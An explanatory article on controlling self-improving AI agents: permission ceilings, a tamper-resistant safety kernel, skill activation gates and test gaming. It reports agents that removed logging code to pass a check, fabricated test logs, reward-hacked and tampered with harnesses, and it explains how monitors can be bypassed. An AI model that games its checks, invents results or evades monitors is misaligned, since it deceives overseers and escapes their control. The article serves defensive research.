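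Attenuation can limit the damage when isolation fails, but only if something outside the sandbox enforces it. If the repair agent's child has a password for the test server only, the live server will reject that password wherever the child uses it. This protection can fail if the live server's password is stored on the same machine, because a child that escapes the sandbox may be able to read it.

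## Permission ceilings the agent cannot change

A company grants permission to an agent as it is on a particular day. Suppose the repair agent gets permission in January to edit the booking page and deploy it to the test server. By June it has a new model, forty more skills and six months of memories, and the January permission still applies. Its sandbox and passwords may work as intended, but nobody has decided that the June agent should have that permission.

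Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined eight coding agents in *When Consent Outlives Context* and found that several carry a user's approval over to later tasks or sessions, even after the circumstances that justified it have changed.

Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that the company decide in advance which changes a permission survives and the most it can ever allow. Simpler remedies have drawbacks. If every change cancelled the permission, the agent would lose it each time it saved a memory. If a person had to approve every action, they would soon do so out of habit. If only a change to the list of tools cancelled the permission, it would survive a new model or new code in an old tool.

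### How a ceiling works

Under this scheme, each grant of permission has three parts. The effect ceiling is the largest set of effects the grant can ever allow. The active authority is the part of that set the agent may use now. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change after which the grant remains valid. A monitor, a program the agent cannot alter, stores the grant and checks every action with a protected effect, such as a change to a server.

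The harness can propose a different active authority as the work proceeds. The monitor then applies the rule

*P* = *P*(proposed) ∩ *B*,

where *B* is the ceiling and *P* is the new active authority. Suppose the ceiling covers editing the booking page, running its tests and deploying it to the test server. If the harness asks for both the test server and the live server, the agent gets only the test server. The agent can give up authority at any time, but to gain any it must meet conditions that the company wrote into the grant. Only a person can raise the ceiling, by issuing a new grant.

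The envelope works separately from the ceiling. Suppose the envelope allows new skills and memories but not a new model provider. If an engineer switches the agent to another provider's model, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if all the agent's possible actions are still below the ceiling.

Cloud companies already use the intersection rule for human users. The Amazon Web Services guide *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes a boundary that caps what a user's account can do. If the boundary covers only three services, and none of them includes account creation, giving the user permission to create new accounts has no effect.

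Changes that are each on the envelope's list can still be dangerous together. An agent might add a software library and later edit a settings file, which together might open a network connection that neither change would open alone. Zhang and Zhang regard this as the main open problem in their model and recommend that the monitor reassess what the agent could do before each action.

### Which changes matter

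Zhang and Zhang list six classes of change that can make an old grant unsuitable. The table applies them to the repair agent.

| Class | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, skill or memory | Test the agent again, and continue only if the envelope allows the change |
| Capability | A new tool or password, or new code in an old tool | Recalculate the active authority |
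| Delegation | A new child agent | Limit the child to its part of the task |
| Task phase | A move from testing to deployment | Tie authority to the phase, with a check between phases |
| Trust context | Text from a bug report, saved as a memory | Record where the text came from, and review high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | A weaker sandbox or approval rule | Stop, and accept such changes only from outside the agent |

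A single event can belong to several classes. For example, if the agent turns a stranger's bug report into a standing rule, both its control state and its trust context change.

The permissions an agent needs can change between phases of a task, even when its model, memories and tools stay the same. The repair agent needs no access to the live server while it edits and tests, but once it has to deploy, it can't finish the job without that access. An agent can also come to need less authority, for example when it replaces an online code checker with a local one. But the monitor can't simply grant whatever the agent needs, because that depends on the agent's own plan, and an attacker who changed the plan would then control the permissions too.

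Conditions outside the task can also change. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent that a company tested in calm markets. If prices start to swing wildly, those tests no longer justify letting it trade alone, and the system might restrict it to making recommendations.

An order approved before the cut may still be waiting in a queue. Shajari's system therefore numbers each version of the agent's authority. If an order was approved under version 41 and the current version is 42, the system rejects it. Shajari has tested this only with a simulated broker.

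### Why good performance cannot raise the ceiling

Many companies plan to give agents more freedom as the agents prove reliable. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends comparing an agent's suggestions with what people decided and what then happened. If the agent's record is good, the company can move from approving each action in advance to reviewing actions afterward, and eventually to full autonomy for that type of operation. But AWS expects some boundaries to stay in place however good the record is, because the consequences of certain actions are unacceptable.

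Under Zhang and Zhang's strict rule, good performance may justify letting an agent use more of its permission ceiling but can never raise the ceiling. A good record shows that the agent is competent but doesn't show that it can resist prompt injection. The agent also helps produce the record used to justify giving it more authority.

Suppose the ceiling includes the live booking page, but the agent starts with access to only the test server and gains access to the live page after twenty clean test deployments. An agent under an attacker's control could behave well twenty times and then misuse its new access, so from the first day the company has to plan for damage to the live page. If access instead required an engineer's signature that the agent could not forge, the company could rely on the test-server limit until an engineer signed.

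*The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) defines four levels of autonomy, from Intern to Principal. To reach the top level, an agent needs eight weeks at the level below, accuracy above 99% and no critical incidents, all of which depend largely on its own conduct. It must also pass adversarial testing and get a risk committee's approval, evidence it should not be able to produce itself.

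Before an agent can leave the second level, people must have accepted more than 95% of its recommendations. This requirement is weaker than it looks because people tend to approve such requests out of habit.

Evidence from the agent's own work is still useful for setting its active authority below the ceiling, because an agent with less active authority has fewer chances to make an honest mistake. If the evidence is misleading, the agent can at worst reach the ceiling, which the company has already accepted. Zhang and Zhang also suggest letting unused permissions lapse, since active authority would otherwise rise to the ceiling and stay there. This reduces everyday exposure but not the worst case, because the agent can earn the permissions back.

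### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to an agent cannot extend its protected effects beyond the ceilings that people have issued. The theorem has four conditions:

1. Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
2. Each request states at least everything that the action will do.
3. All authority in use, including authority that an agent has delegated, lies within a ceiling that a person issued.
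4. The agent cannot alter the monitor.

Let Req(*a*) be the effects that the request for action *a* states, and Eff(*S*, *a*) the effects that the action really has when the agent is in state *S*. For every action that the monitor allows,

Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*.

The real effects lie within the request because requests are complete. The monitor refuses any request outside the active authority *P*, and the intersection rule keeps *P* within the ceiling *B*. The real effects therefore stay within *B* however often the agent changes its state *S*. Although the proof is easy, it is difficult to make a system meet these conditions.

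**Every effect passes the monitor.** A live server's password left on the test machine breaks this condition, just as it defeats isolation. AWS's guide describes a less obvious gap. If an administrator attaches a permission to a stored secret that names a user who may read it, that user can read the secret even if the boundary does not include the service that stores it. The boundary has to forbid the action explicitly to prevent this.

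**Each request covers at least everything the action will do.** Zhang and Zhang describe a failure that occurs without this condition. A harness loads a new network tool but does not notify the monitor. The agent then sets its test program to send the output to an outside server. The monitor still has the old list of tools, so it treats each request as a local test and approves it. Every test run sends data out, and nothing limits the number of runs. This happens even though the other three conditions hold.

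Something similar can happen with real software. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, studied a GitHub tool that creates a code repository. If the request contains only a name, version 1.4 makes the repository private and version 1.3 makes it public. Suppose the agent writes the request while version 1.4 is running, and an engineer rolls back to version 1.3 before the request runs. Private code may then end up in a public repository, even though neither the request nor the approval has changed. Comparing tool descriptions doesn't always reveal such differences. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database tool, can change a database even in read-only mode, while a later version with the same description blocks such changes.

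Kim and Kang's solution ties each waiting request to the version it was written for. A newer or older version may handle the request only if an earlier analysis shows that the effects stay within what the company approved. In a test with six waiting requests, the system completed the three that would still create private repositories and blocked the three that would have created public ones. A rule requiring the exact original version blocked all six.

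An agent that can run shell commands can run any program, and no monitor can predict the effects of every program. The monitor therefore has to overestimate those effects and refuse some harmless actions. Another option is to control the effects directly. A sandbox without a network connection would stop the test program's leak whatever its request stated, and L3M's tokens serve the same purpose for tools that go through its harness.

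**Delegated authority stays within a ceiling.** In AWS's guide, a junior administrator may create accounts only with the company's standard boundary attached. These accounts can have file storage access that the administrator lacks. The child can therefore have more authority than its parent, but it stays within the ceiling a senior person set, so the theorem still holds. Zhang and Zhang's more detailed version is stricter and gives a child only the part of its parent's authority that its task needs.

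The detailed version also requires each action to fit within a single grant. Otherwise, an agent with one grant to read customer records and another to write to a public page could combine them to justify a command that publishes the records.

Even when all four conditions hold, an agent can read a secret in one permitted action and send it out in another, because the theorem limits individual effects but not the flow of information between them. L3M's grants allow the same leak. To limit the flow of information, a company needs something like Muruaga's session history.

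**The agent cannot alter the monitor.** If the approval rules are stored in a file in the same repository as the booking page, the monitor permits an edit to that file as an ordinary change. That edit can switch off every later check.

### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026), a paper from the AI company ARYA Labs, describes a monitor designed so that an agent cannot tamper with it. The paper uses "kernel" to mean a small program that approves or refuses another program's actions. Safety checks often run inside the agent's own process, where the agent may be able to replace them. For example, a Python program can replace parts of its own code while it is running.

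The kernel runs as a separate process. The agent can send it requests but cannot change its code, settings or stored data. The agent's actions must pass four checkpoints: at the web server, in the application, at each tool call, and in the software that contacts the kernel. Any of them can refuse a request, and the build fails if one is missing.

The kernel's enforcement routes are the kinds of request it accepts. Compiling the kernel fixes these routes, so adding one means rebuilding and reinstalling it. Some of the rules behind the routes can still change while the kernel runs, such as the list of code modules that a worker program may load. Only programs with a worker role can request such changes, and the system checks each request first. A company that wants a true ceiling would have to ensure that the agent cannot use this role to widen its own permissions.

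Under a rule that Dobrin and Chmiel call "no kernel, no agent", the agent also will not start if it cannot reach the kernel. If the connection fails later, the agent can take no further consequential actions.

This design mainly supports two of the theorem's conditions: every effect passes through the monitor, and the agent cannot alter the monitor. It does not work out what an approved action will do. It also has no formal policy yet on which self-modifications to permit, so the company still has to supply the ceiling and the envelope.

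Dobrin and Chmiel tested the kernel on a copy of their company's self-improving system, which proposes and applies changes to its own components. They replaced its usual behaviour with an adversary that made 1,000 attempts to modify the system and escape control. The kernel blocked all 704 attempts that targeted the safety-critical core, which includes the kernel and its policies, and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. With the emergency stop on, the kernel blocked 300 further changes, including 91 harmless ones. In a separate set of 6,240 requests, many with forged or reused approvals, the kernel wrongly allowed none.

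These results show that the kernel enforces its rules under repeated attack, but they are weaker evidence about attacks the researchers did not think to include. The kernel rejected all 704 attempts on the core for the same reason, the lack of a signed approval, so they were not 704 different tests. The researchers also assumed that the adversary could not read the key used to sign approvals. They did not confirm that the changes the kernel allowed had lasting effects, and no outside team has tried to break the system.

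Dobrin and Chmiel also used automated proof tools to check that the system refuses requests when the kernel is unavailable. One proof covers a simplified model of the checkpoints. Another covers the real function that decides whether to try contacting the kernel, but that function has only twelve possible inputs. The code that checks signatures and applies policies has been tested but not proved correct.

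Ordinary bugs are a more likely problem. When the developers rewrote the kernel in a new programming language, daily checks of the live system found nine differences in behaviour that earlier tests had missed.

### When the kernel fails

An agent that stops whenever its kernel is unavailable is safer but less reliable. If the kernel works 99.9% of the time, the agent is down for nearly nine hours a year in addition to its own failures. An attacker who can't get past the kernel may still overload it and stop the agent. Dobrin and Chmiel accept these drawbacks and leave the company that runs the system to handle them.

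The delay in normal use seems tolerable. With 20 requests at a time, the kernel answered 99% of them within about half a second. If the repair agent needed 200 approvals for a job and each took that long, it would wait less than two minutes in total. Performance worsened in a short trial with 100 requests at a time, and the developers don't yet know how the kernel behaves at its limit.

A badly timed stop can do damage. If the kernel crashes during a deployment, the live server may be left only partly updated, and the repair agent can't restore the old version because that also needs the kernel's approval. The company should have an engineer or a separate recovery program restore it.

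Google made the opposite choice after its cloud services failed on 12 June 2025. They failed because a policy change triggered a new policy check that lacked proper error handling, according to the incident report quoted by Willison (2025). Google then planned to let requests through whenever such a check fails, according to a copy of the report on Ventrata's status page. That makes sense for usage quotas, where a missed check may only let a customer use too much of a service, but if an agent can delete customer data, a missed check removes its permission ceiling. A company could reasonably let its agent keep reading and testing in a sandbox during an outage and block only irreversible actions.

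### Permitted actions for the wrong purpose

A ceiling does not depend on why an agent acts, so it cannot stop an agent from misusing its permissions. The customer service agent that learned to give unnecessary refunds would pass every check, because its job requires it to give refunds.

Zhang and Zhang accept the objection and reply that the theorem covers only the outer limit. Their model separately checks whether an action fits the task's goal and phase, which they admit can require judgement. Too strict a judgement blocks useful work, while too lenient a one may let the agent pursue the wrong goal, though the agent's effects still can't go beyond the ceiling. They suggest choosing goals and phases from a fixed list to leave less room for interpretation. They also want the monitor to enforce an explicit policy instead of inferring people's preferences.

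The kernel ignores the agent's intent and checks only what the company has authorized. Dobrin and Chmiel see this as an advantage because the kernel's refusals do not depend on the model having good aims. Some earlier research tried to give AI systems an incentive to accept being switched off, whereas the kernel is meant to stop an agent whatever its incentives are.

The reply is convincing for harms that a company can rule out completely, such as deleting customer records. It is weaker for refunds, where the harm comes from taking a necessary action too often. A grant can also cap the number of protected actions, so the company could allow fifty refunds and require a new grant for more. This would limit the loss, but fifty customers could still receive money they were not owed.

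The company also has to set the ceiling low enough to prevent harm without repeatedly interrupting useful work. Zhang and Zhang give no general method for choosing it and have not measured how often their scheme would suspend an agent over a harmless change.

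## Activation gates for new skills

A permission ceiling limits what a skill can affect, but not how well the skill works. If the repair agent's deployment helper skips the database backup, it may stay within every permission the company has granted and still lose data. An activation gate gives the company a chance to catch the fault before the agent uses the helper. If *M*ᵣ₋₁ is the skill library after one round of work and *S*ᵣ is the set of skills the agent writes in the next round, then

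*M*ᵣ = *M*ᵣ₋₁ ∪ *G*(*S*ᵣ),

where the gate *G* keeps only the skills that pass. Without a gate, every new skill enters the library.

A sandbox limits what a skill can reach each time it runs, whether the skill is good or bad. A gate accepts or rejects the skill once, before first use, and often needs a sandbox to run its tests safely. Monitoring then tracks the skill in real work. It is still needed because, as *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports, skills also fail when an agent retrieves the wrong one, uses it in the wrong situation or follows it too rigidly. The deployment helper could pass every test and still do damage on a server with a different layout.

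The gate's decision applies only to the version it tested. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) requires an agent to get a person's approval before editing a skill it has loaded. The system logs the request even if the person refuses it. After an approved edit, the skill must pass verification again before the next session.

### Automatic tests and human review

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) lists four kinds of gate: running the skill against tests, asking a language model to review it, proving that it obeys formal rules, and asking a person. The choice depends partly on what the skill contains. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), the strongest evidence for a skill with code comes from unit tests, small programs that check that the code gives the right result. Written instructions have no code to test, so the system relies on weaker evidence, such as trial runs in a sandbox and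 feedback from later use.

*Memento-Skills* (Memento-Team, 2026) describes an agent with an automatic gate. When the agent fails a task, a model identifies the skill most responsible and the system rewrites it. The system then generates a test case, runs the new version on it and has a model judge the result. If the new version fails, the system restores the old one.

The agent correctly answered 66.0% of 65 unseen questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, compared with 52.3% for a version that could not rewrite or add skills. On 342 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the scores were 38.7% and 17.9%. The weaker version lacked both the rewriting process and the gate, so these results don't show how much the gate contributed. A single test case also gives little protection, because a rewrite that breaks one use in five will pass it 80%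 of the time.

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports that the CoEvoSkills system's success rate on SkillsBench fell from 71.1% to 41.1% when its developers removed the model that checked new skills.

Warp, which makes software for developers, has people review the changes instead. Its agent Buzz finds social media posts about the company and drafts replies. Staff write the final replies and mark in a chat channel what they did with each suggestion. Once a day, Buzz compares its suggestions with what the staff did and proposes edits to its own skills. Warp's *Agents Need Feedback Loops, Not Perfect Prompts* explains that each proposal arrives as a pull request, a set of file changes that somebody has to approve. The pull request shows the feedback, the principle Buzz drew from it and the exact edit. Buzz keeps using the old skill until a person merges the change.

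An automatic test would be hard to build here because the company can't publish a batch of bad replies to find out whether customers trust it less. A reviewer can judge tone directly and spot a lesson that is too narrow. For example, if a colleague says a reply sounds like marketing, the agent may add a rule against mentioning prices in the first sentence, when the useful lesson is to show sympathy to an annoyed customer before selling anything.

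Warp's *Build a self-improving agent* tells reviewers to check for such disguised rules. It also limits what the agent may edit. In its example, an agent that sorts bug reports can propose changes to one project's skill file but not to the file that all projects share.

The feedback can be wrong too. In Anthropic's May 2026 webinar *How Warp builds self improving agents on Claude*, a viewer asked what happens when a junior developer gives bad advice. Warp's founder suggested collecting more feedback and having the agent check it, and said that a person still decides whether to change the skill. In the demonstration, the agent had proposed an edit after three comments from one colleague.

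Warp tries to make human review of skill changes quick. Kodithala's *The missing feedback loop for software factories* describes automatic scorers that grade about a quarter of the coding agents' runs. Another agent looks for the causes of failures and proposes changes to skills in a standard format meant to make approval easy. Staff merged more than ten of these changes in a few days, including one that followed a run in which a coding agent took 275 actions to check a one-line visual fix.

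Kodithala does not report how many proposals staff rejected, so it is unclear how many bad edits the review catches. Reviewers who approve edits quickly can start doing so automatically, as people often do with permission requests. Review also can't replace testing, because a reviewer can't tell from reading a sensible-looking edit whether it will make the agent worse at other tasks.

### Cold, Warm and Hot skills

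In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) propose Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, a gate made up of several automatic checks. They argue that a bad skill does lasting damage because the agent reads its existing skills while writing new ones and can copy the mistake. In their experiment, removing the harmful skills later recovered little of the lost performance.

Every new skill starts in the Cold tier, where the system stores it but the agent can't see it. To reach the Warm tier, it has to pass three checks:

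1. A program checks the format, for example whether the skill has a name and states when to use it.
2. In a replay, the agent attempts 14 reserved tasks with the new skill and without it. The skill passes if the success rate is no lower with it.
3. A language model reads the skill once and looks for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe operations.

The replay accepts a tie because a skill that makes no difference alone may help in combination with others. It probably uses more compute than any other check. Only the grading works without calls to a language model, since the agent itself runs on one, though Shang and colleagues count the whole replay as needing none. In their main experiment, an attempt at a task used roughly 0.85 million tokens. At that rate, one pass through the 14 tasks uses about 12 million tokens for each new skill.

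The agent cannot see Warm skills yet. A second gate tests them together and promotes some to the Hot tier. The harness puts only Hot skills into the agent's instructions.

### Skills that are harmful only together

Let *R*(*M*) be the share of test tasks the agent solves with library *M*. The gain from adding a set of skills *A* is

*g*(*A*) = *R*(*M* ∪ *A*) − *R*(*M*).

A skill *s* is harmful by itself if *g*({*s*}) < 0. Two skills *a* and *b* are harmful only in combination if

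*g*({*a*}) ≥ 0, *g*({*b*}) ≥ 0 and *g*({*a*, *b*}) < 0.

Suppose the repair agent solves 10 of 14 test tasks with its current library. It writes skill *a*, which deletes old releases before each installation to free disk space, and skill *b*, which reinstalls the previous release if errors rise. The agent still solves 10 tasks with *a* alone, and solves 11 with *b* alone. With both, it solves only 8, because *b* looks for a release that *a* has deleted. The gains are

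*g*({*a*}) = 0, *g*({*b*}) = 1/14 and *g*({*a*, *b*}) = −2/14.

Both skills pass the replay, since neither lowers the success rate by itself. The second gate catches the conflict by building the Hot set one skill at a time. At each step it adds the Warm skill that raises measured success the most, and it stops when no remaining skill would raise it. Here it adds *b*, which raises measured success from 10 to 11. Adding *a* would then lower it to 8, so *a* stays Warm.

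This is called greedy selection because it takes the best next step without looking further ahead. The alternative, testing every possible set, would take 32,768 tests for 15 skills. Shang and colleagues say their method needs no more than 14 joint tests per round, each an average of three runs. That figure fits a version that ranks the skills once and tries them in order. Retesting every remaining skill after each addition could take up to 105 joint tests.

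Greedy selection can miss skills that help only together. For example, one skill might record which files each release changed, and another might use those records to trace faults. If neither raises the score alone, the gate will reject both.

### Results on Terminal-Bench 2

Shang and colleagues tested the gate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult, automatically graded command-line tasks. They used 50 tasks to generate skills and track progress, 14 for the gate's own tests, and 25 for a final test. The agent, which ran on a model called Hy3, solved 46% of the 50 tasks with three general skills written by people. It then worked through those tasks in five rounds, writing new skills after each round.

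| Round | Success without a gate | Skills without a gate | Success with the gate | Hot skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

Without the gate, the agent improved for three rounds and then lost most of the gain. With the gate, success rose every round, and the final library was about a fifth as large as without it. The gate seems to have held success back slightly in round two, perhaps because it kept out some useful skills. On the 17 hardest tasks, the agent's final success rate was 59% with the gate and 35% without it, a difference of four tasks.

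The exact peak is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Its success rates for easy, medium and hard tasks give the ungated agent an overall rate of about 62% in round two and 60% in round three, the reverse of the totals in the table. Both sets of figures show the later decline.

To see which checks mattered, the researchers removed one at a time and looked at the result after round five.

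| Check removed | Success | Hot skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37 |
| Format check | 70% | 37 |
| Language-model review | 68% | 40 |
| Greedy selection | 64% | 58 |
| Replay | 62% | 45 |

The replay contributed most, which makes sense because it is the only one of the three individual checks that tests the agent's behaviour. Removing greedy selection let in 21 more skills and lowered success by 8 points, although each had passed the individual checks. This fits the idea that skills can conflict. Shang and colleagues conclude that none of the checks can replace another, but their evidence for the format check is a difference of one task in fifty.

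The skills also helped other models. The researchers tested five models on the 25 final tasks, using the 37 Hot skills without further changes.

| Model | Three hand-written skills | 37 gated skills |
|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 32% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36% | 52% |

All five models solved two to four more tasks each. The gains are small but consistent, so the skills probably contain some general knowledge of command-line work.

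### Small tests and lucky results

The agent's score rose to 72% on the same 50 tasks it had used to write its skills. A skill from round one could therefore help in round two simply because it described how to solve a task the agent would see again. Shang and colleagues call these figures an optimistic upper bound. On the 25 final tasks, Hy3 reached 44% with the gated skills.

They do not report a score for the ungated library on those 25 tasks, so the final test cannot show that the gate helped. The only direct comparison on fresh tasks uses 200 short exercises from another benchmark, InterCode NL2Bash, in which the agent turns a request into a single command. The agent solved 57.5% with the three hand-written skills, 65.5% with the ungated library of 179 skills and 69.0% with the gated library. The two libraries differ by seven tasks, which could easily be chance. Shang and colleagues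 suggest that bad skills do less damage in short tasks because the agent uses few of them at a time.

The main results are also noisy, with 95% confidence intervals about 30 percentage points wide. If each of the 50 tasks counts as one independent trial, a gap as large as the ungated agent's fall from 62% to 50% would appear by chance more than 20% of the time. The final gap between 72% and 50% is stronger evidence, since one that large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. Shang and colleagues rely on the shapes of the two curves, one rising throughout and the other rising and falling. But each round builds on the skills from the round before, so a lucky or unlucky start can affect the whole curve, and the paper shows only one curve for each setup.

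Each gate decision is based on even less data. Suppose a new skill lowers the agent's true success rate from 60% to 50%. If the agent attempts each of the 14 tasks once with the skill and once without it, the skill passes the replay more than a third of the time. With three attempts at each task, it passes about a fifth of the time.

Another problem with choosing the best of several candidates is that the winner may just have been lucky. If an agent solves 70% of tasks on average, the best of five identical copies will score about 87% on a test of nine tasks. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, measured this effect in three systems that rewrite a skill and keep the edits that score best on a gate of 9 to 30 tasks. They calculated how much improvement each gate would show if every candidate were identical to the original,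 and found that luck alone could produce gains as large as those reported for the systems.

On new tasks, the sixteen rewritten skills were on average only 0.1 percentage points better than the human-written original. They also made the agent read about 16% more text. Of 97 edits, 91 made the skill longer, and about half of the added rules required the agent to recheck its work.

One of the three systems was SkillOpt, whose gate accepts an edit only if it strictly raises the score on separate validation tasks. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 19 to 25 points with GPT-5.5 compared with having no skill, whereas Zhou and colleagues started from a good hand-written one. When they started from a three-word skill instead, two of the systems gained 18 and 19 points on a set of business tasks, but only matched the results from the hand-written skill. Much of the benefit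 of automatic rewriting may therefore come from having a reasonable skill at all.

This shows that passing a small test is weak evidence of improvement, though it does not directly test Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, which adds many separate skills and can also reject harmful combinations. Zhou and colleagues recommend accepting an edit only if its gain is larger than selection alone would produce. A company could also occasionally test the agent on a second set of tasks that the gate never uses, to see whether the agent is really improving.

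### What task success leaves out

A deployment helper can pass every test of whether the new release works even if it skips the database backup or prints the server's password in a log. The backup matters only when something goes wrong, which may not happen during the test. To catch these faults, the gate has to check side effects as well as results, for example by looking for a recent backup and searching the logs for passwords.

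Rare harms are harder to catch in testing. If a skill destroys data in 1% of uses, running it three times on each of 14 tasks gives only about a 34% chance of seeing this at least once. An engineer who reads the script might notice immediately that it makes no backup, which is a good reason to keep human review for skills that can do serious damage. Tests can also miss problems because the agent learns to pass them without doing the work properly.

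Sometimes the task itself is harmful. Mao and colleagues mixed malicious tasks with harmless ones and tested 21 combinations of harness and method. Learning from experience raised success on the harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but raised harm on the malicious tasks in 17. SkillOpt's gate counted a completed malicious task as a success because the agent had done what the user asked, so an edit that made the agent better at stealing data could pass. However, SkillOpt's skills caused no harm in the final harmless tasks.

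Mao and colleagues also compared checks for usefulness alone with their own system, SafeEvolve, which uses a model to look for unsafe steps and remove them. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a small set of harmless tasks. The table gives averages for two learning methods on OpenClaw.

| Check | Unsafe share of new skills | Final tasks with harm | Final tasks completed |
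|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 26.1% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 18.8% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 19.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Checking only for usefulness reduced harm considerably and gave the best performance. But about a quarter of the new skills were still unsafe, and the agent loaded an unsafe skill in 31% of the final tasks, almost as often as with no check (35%). SafeEvolve reduced that to 9%, but the agent completed far fewer tasks because the repairs sometimes removed steps it needed. SafeEvolve-UP recovered most of that loss. Each row covers only 150 final tasks, so the difference in harm between checking for usefulness and SafeEvolve is six tasks.

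Verifier-as-Gatekeeper's language-model review also checks for unsafe operations, but Shang and colleagues measured only its effect on task success, not how many dangerous skills it blocks.

Some conditions for safe use change from day to day, so a single check before activation isn't enough. *SkillHarness* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer and whose skills have "risk guards", conditions that must hold before the agent can activate the skill. The repair agent's helper could have a guard that requires a database backup from the past hour. The guard would then stop the helper from deploying if that day's backup had failed, even though the helper had passed all its tests the month before.

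## When the agent games the test that admits its changes

An activation gate is only as good as its test. Suppose the gate for deployment helpers installs a trial release and checks that the booking page returns "OK". A helper that works will pass, but so will one that makes the page return "OK" even when the page is broken. If the repair agent writes many helpers and keeps whichever scores best, it may well end up with one that exploits a flaw in the test, even if it wasn't trying to cheat.

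According to *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), an agent should adopt a change only if the change raises its expected success on its users' tasks, *J*. A gate cannot measure *J* directly. It has only a test score, *J* + *e*, where *e* is the test's error for that version of the agent. If it accepts every change that raises the score, its condition is

Δ*J* + Δ*e* > 0.

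A change can therefore pass by raising *e* alone. Part of the error is luck, which averages out over more trials, but an exploit can work on every trial.

### Three ways to protect a test

The most basic protection is that the agent cannot edit the test. Otherwise it can simply delete a check that its helper fails.

A test is also harder to exploit if the agent cannot see it. An agent that knows which page the gate will load could write a helper that updates only that page. Verifier-as-Gatekeeper avoids this by replaying tasks that were not used to write the skills. A hidden test becomes less secret over time, though, because the agent learns a little about it from every score it receives.

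Finally, someone other than the agent should write the test. An agent that leaves the database backup out of a helper will probably leave it out of the helper's test too. Language models that act as judges have a related weakness. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) cites evidence that they favour their own output even when it is worse.

AIDE², the system that rewrote a research agent's harness, guarded against gaming mainly by judging each rewrite on data hidden from the research agent. But the agent proposing the rewrites saw the resulting scores, so it could have learned something about the hidden data over 99 attempts. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final research agent on four benchmarks not used in the run. On all four, it matched or beat the version the company's engineers had built.

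They also measured reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the intended work. On a separate set of tasks, the rate fell from 55% to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for the engineers' version. The fall is encouraging because nothing in the run selected for it. But one run cannot show that the hidden data caused it, and 32% is still high.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's hypothetical machine needed a proof before it could change itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a trial. They started with one coding agent, which could run commands and edit files, and ran 80 rounds of four steps:

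1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The resulting agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more.
4. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

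The last rule is much looser than an activation gate, and it seems to have helped. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a gate that rejected every drop in score would have ended that lineage. A company could use a loose rule for an experimental archive and a strict one for agents that do real work.

Besides the gains on SWE-bench, the system raised its score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned to edit a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, and to try several solutions and pick the best. These improvements carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the run. With that model, the best agent solved 59.5% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent.

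Zhang and colleagues ran everything in sandboxes with time limits and restricted web access. Agents could rewrite their own code but not the rules for the archive or for choosing parents, and the system kept a record of every change. The researchers found no harmful behaviour in the agents the system produced.

In a side experiment, however, one agent gamed a check. Its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a command and its results as ordinary text, such as a report that six tests had passed, without running anything. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that these invented logs stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code as having passed.

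To test whether the system could fix this problem itself, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log at every real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. Each agent received a score between 0 and 2 for avoiding this on three tasks. One agent reached 1.67 without gaming the test. Another reached 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage because it had removed the code that logged the markers, even though it had been instructed not to change them.

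The agents could not see the checking functions during this run, and Zhang and colleagues found that gaming was more frequent when they could. But hiding the functions was not enough, because they relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. The company has to protect the test and everything it reads, for example by having a program outside the agent record the tool calls. The cheating agent would have ranked first on score alone, but Sakana AI credits the record of changes with exposing the trick.

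Unreliable edits may be common in ordinary runs too. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to check the changes made in published self-improvement runs for edits that undermined results, records or access rules. The model flagged at least one such edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds, and in 18.3% to 84.6% of rounds for three other self-improving systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine's final best agents had an average of 3.5 flagged problems each, some from the first ten rounds.

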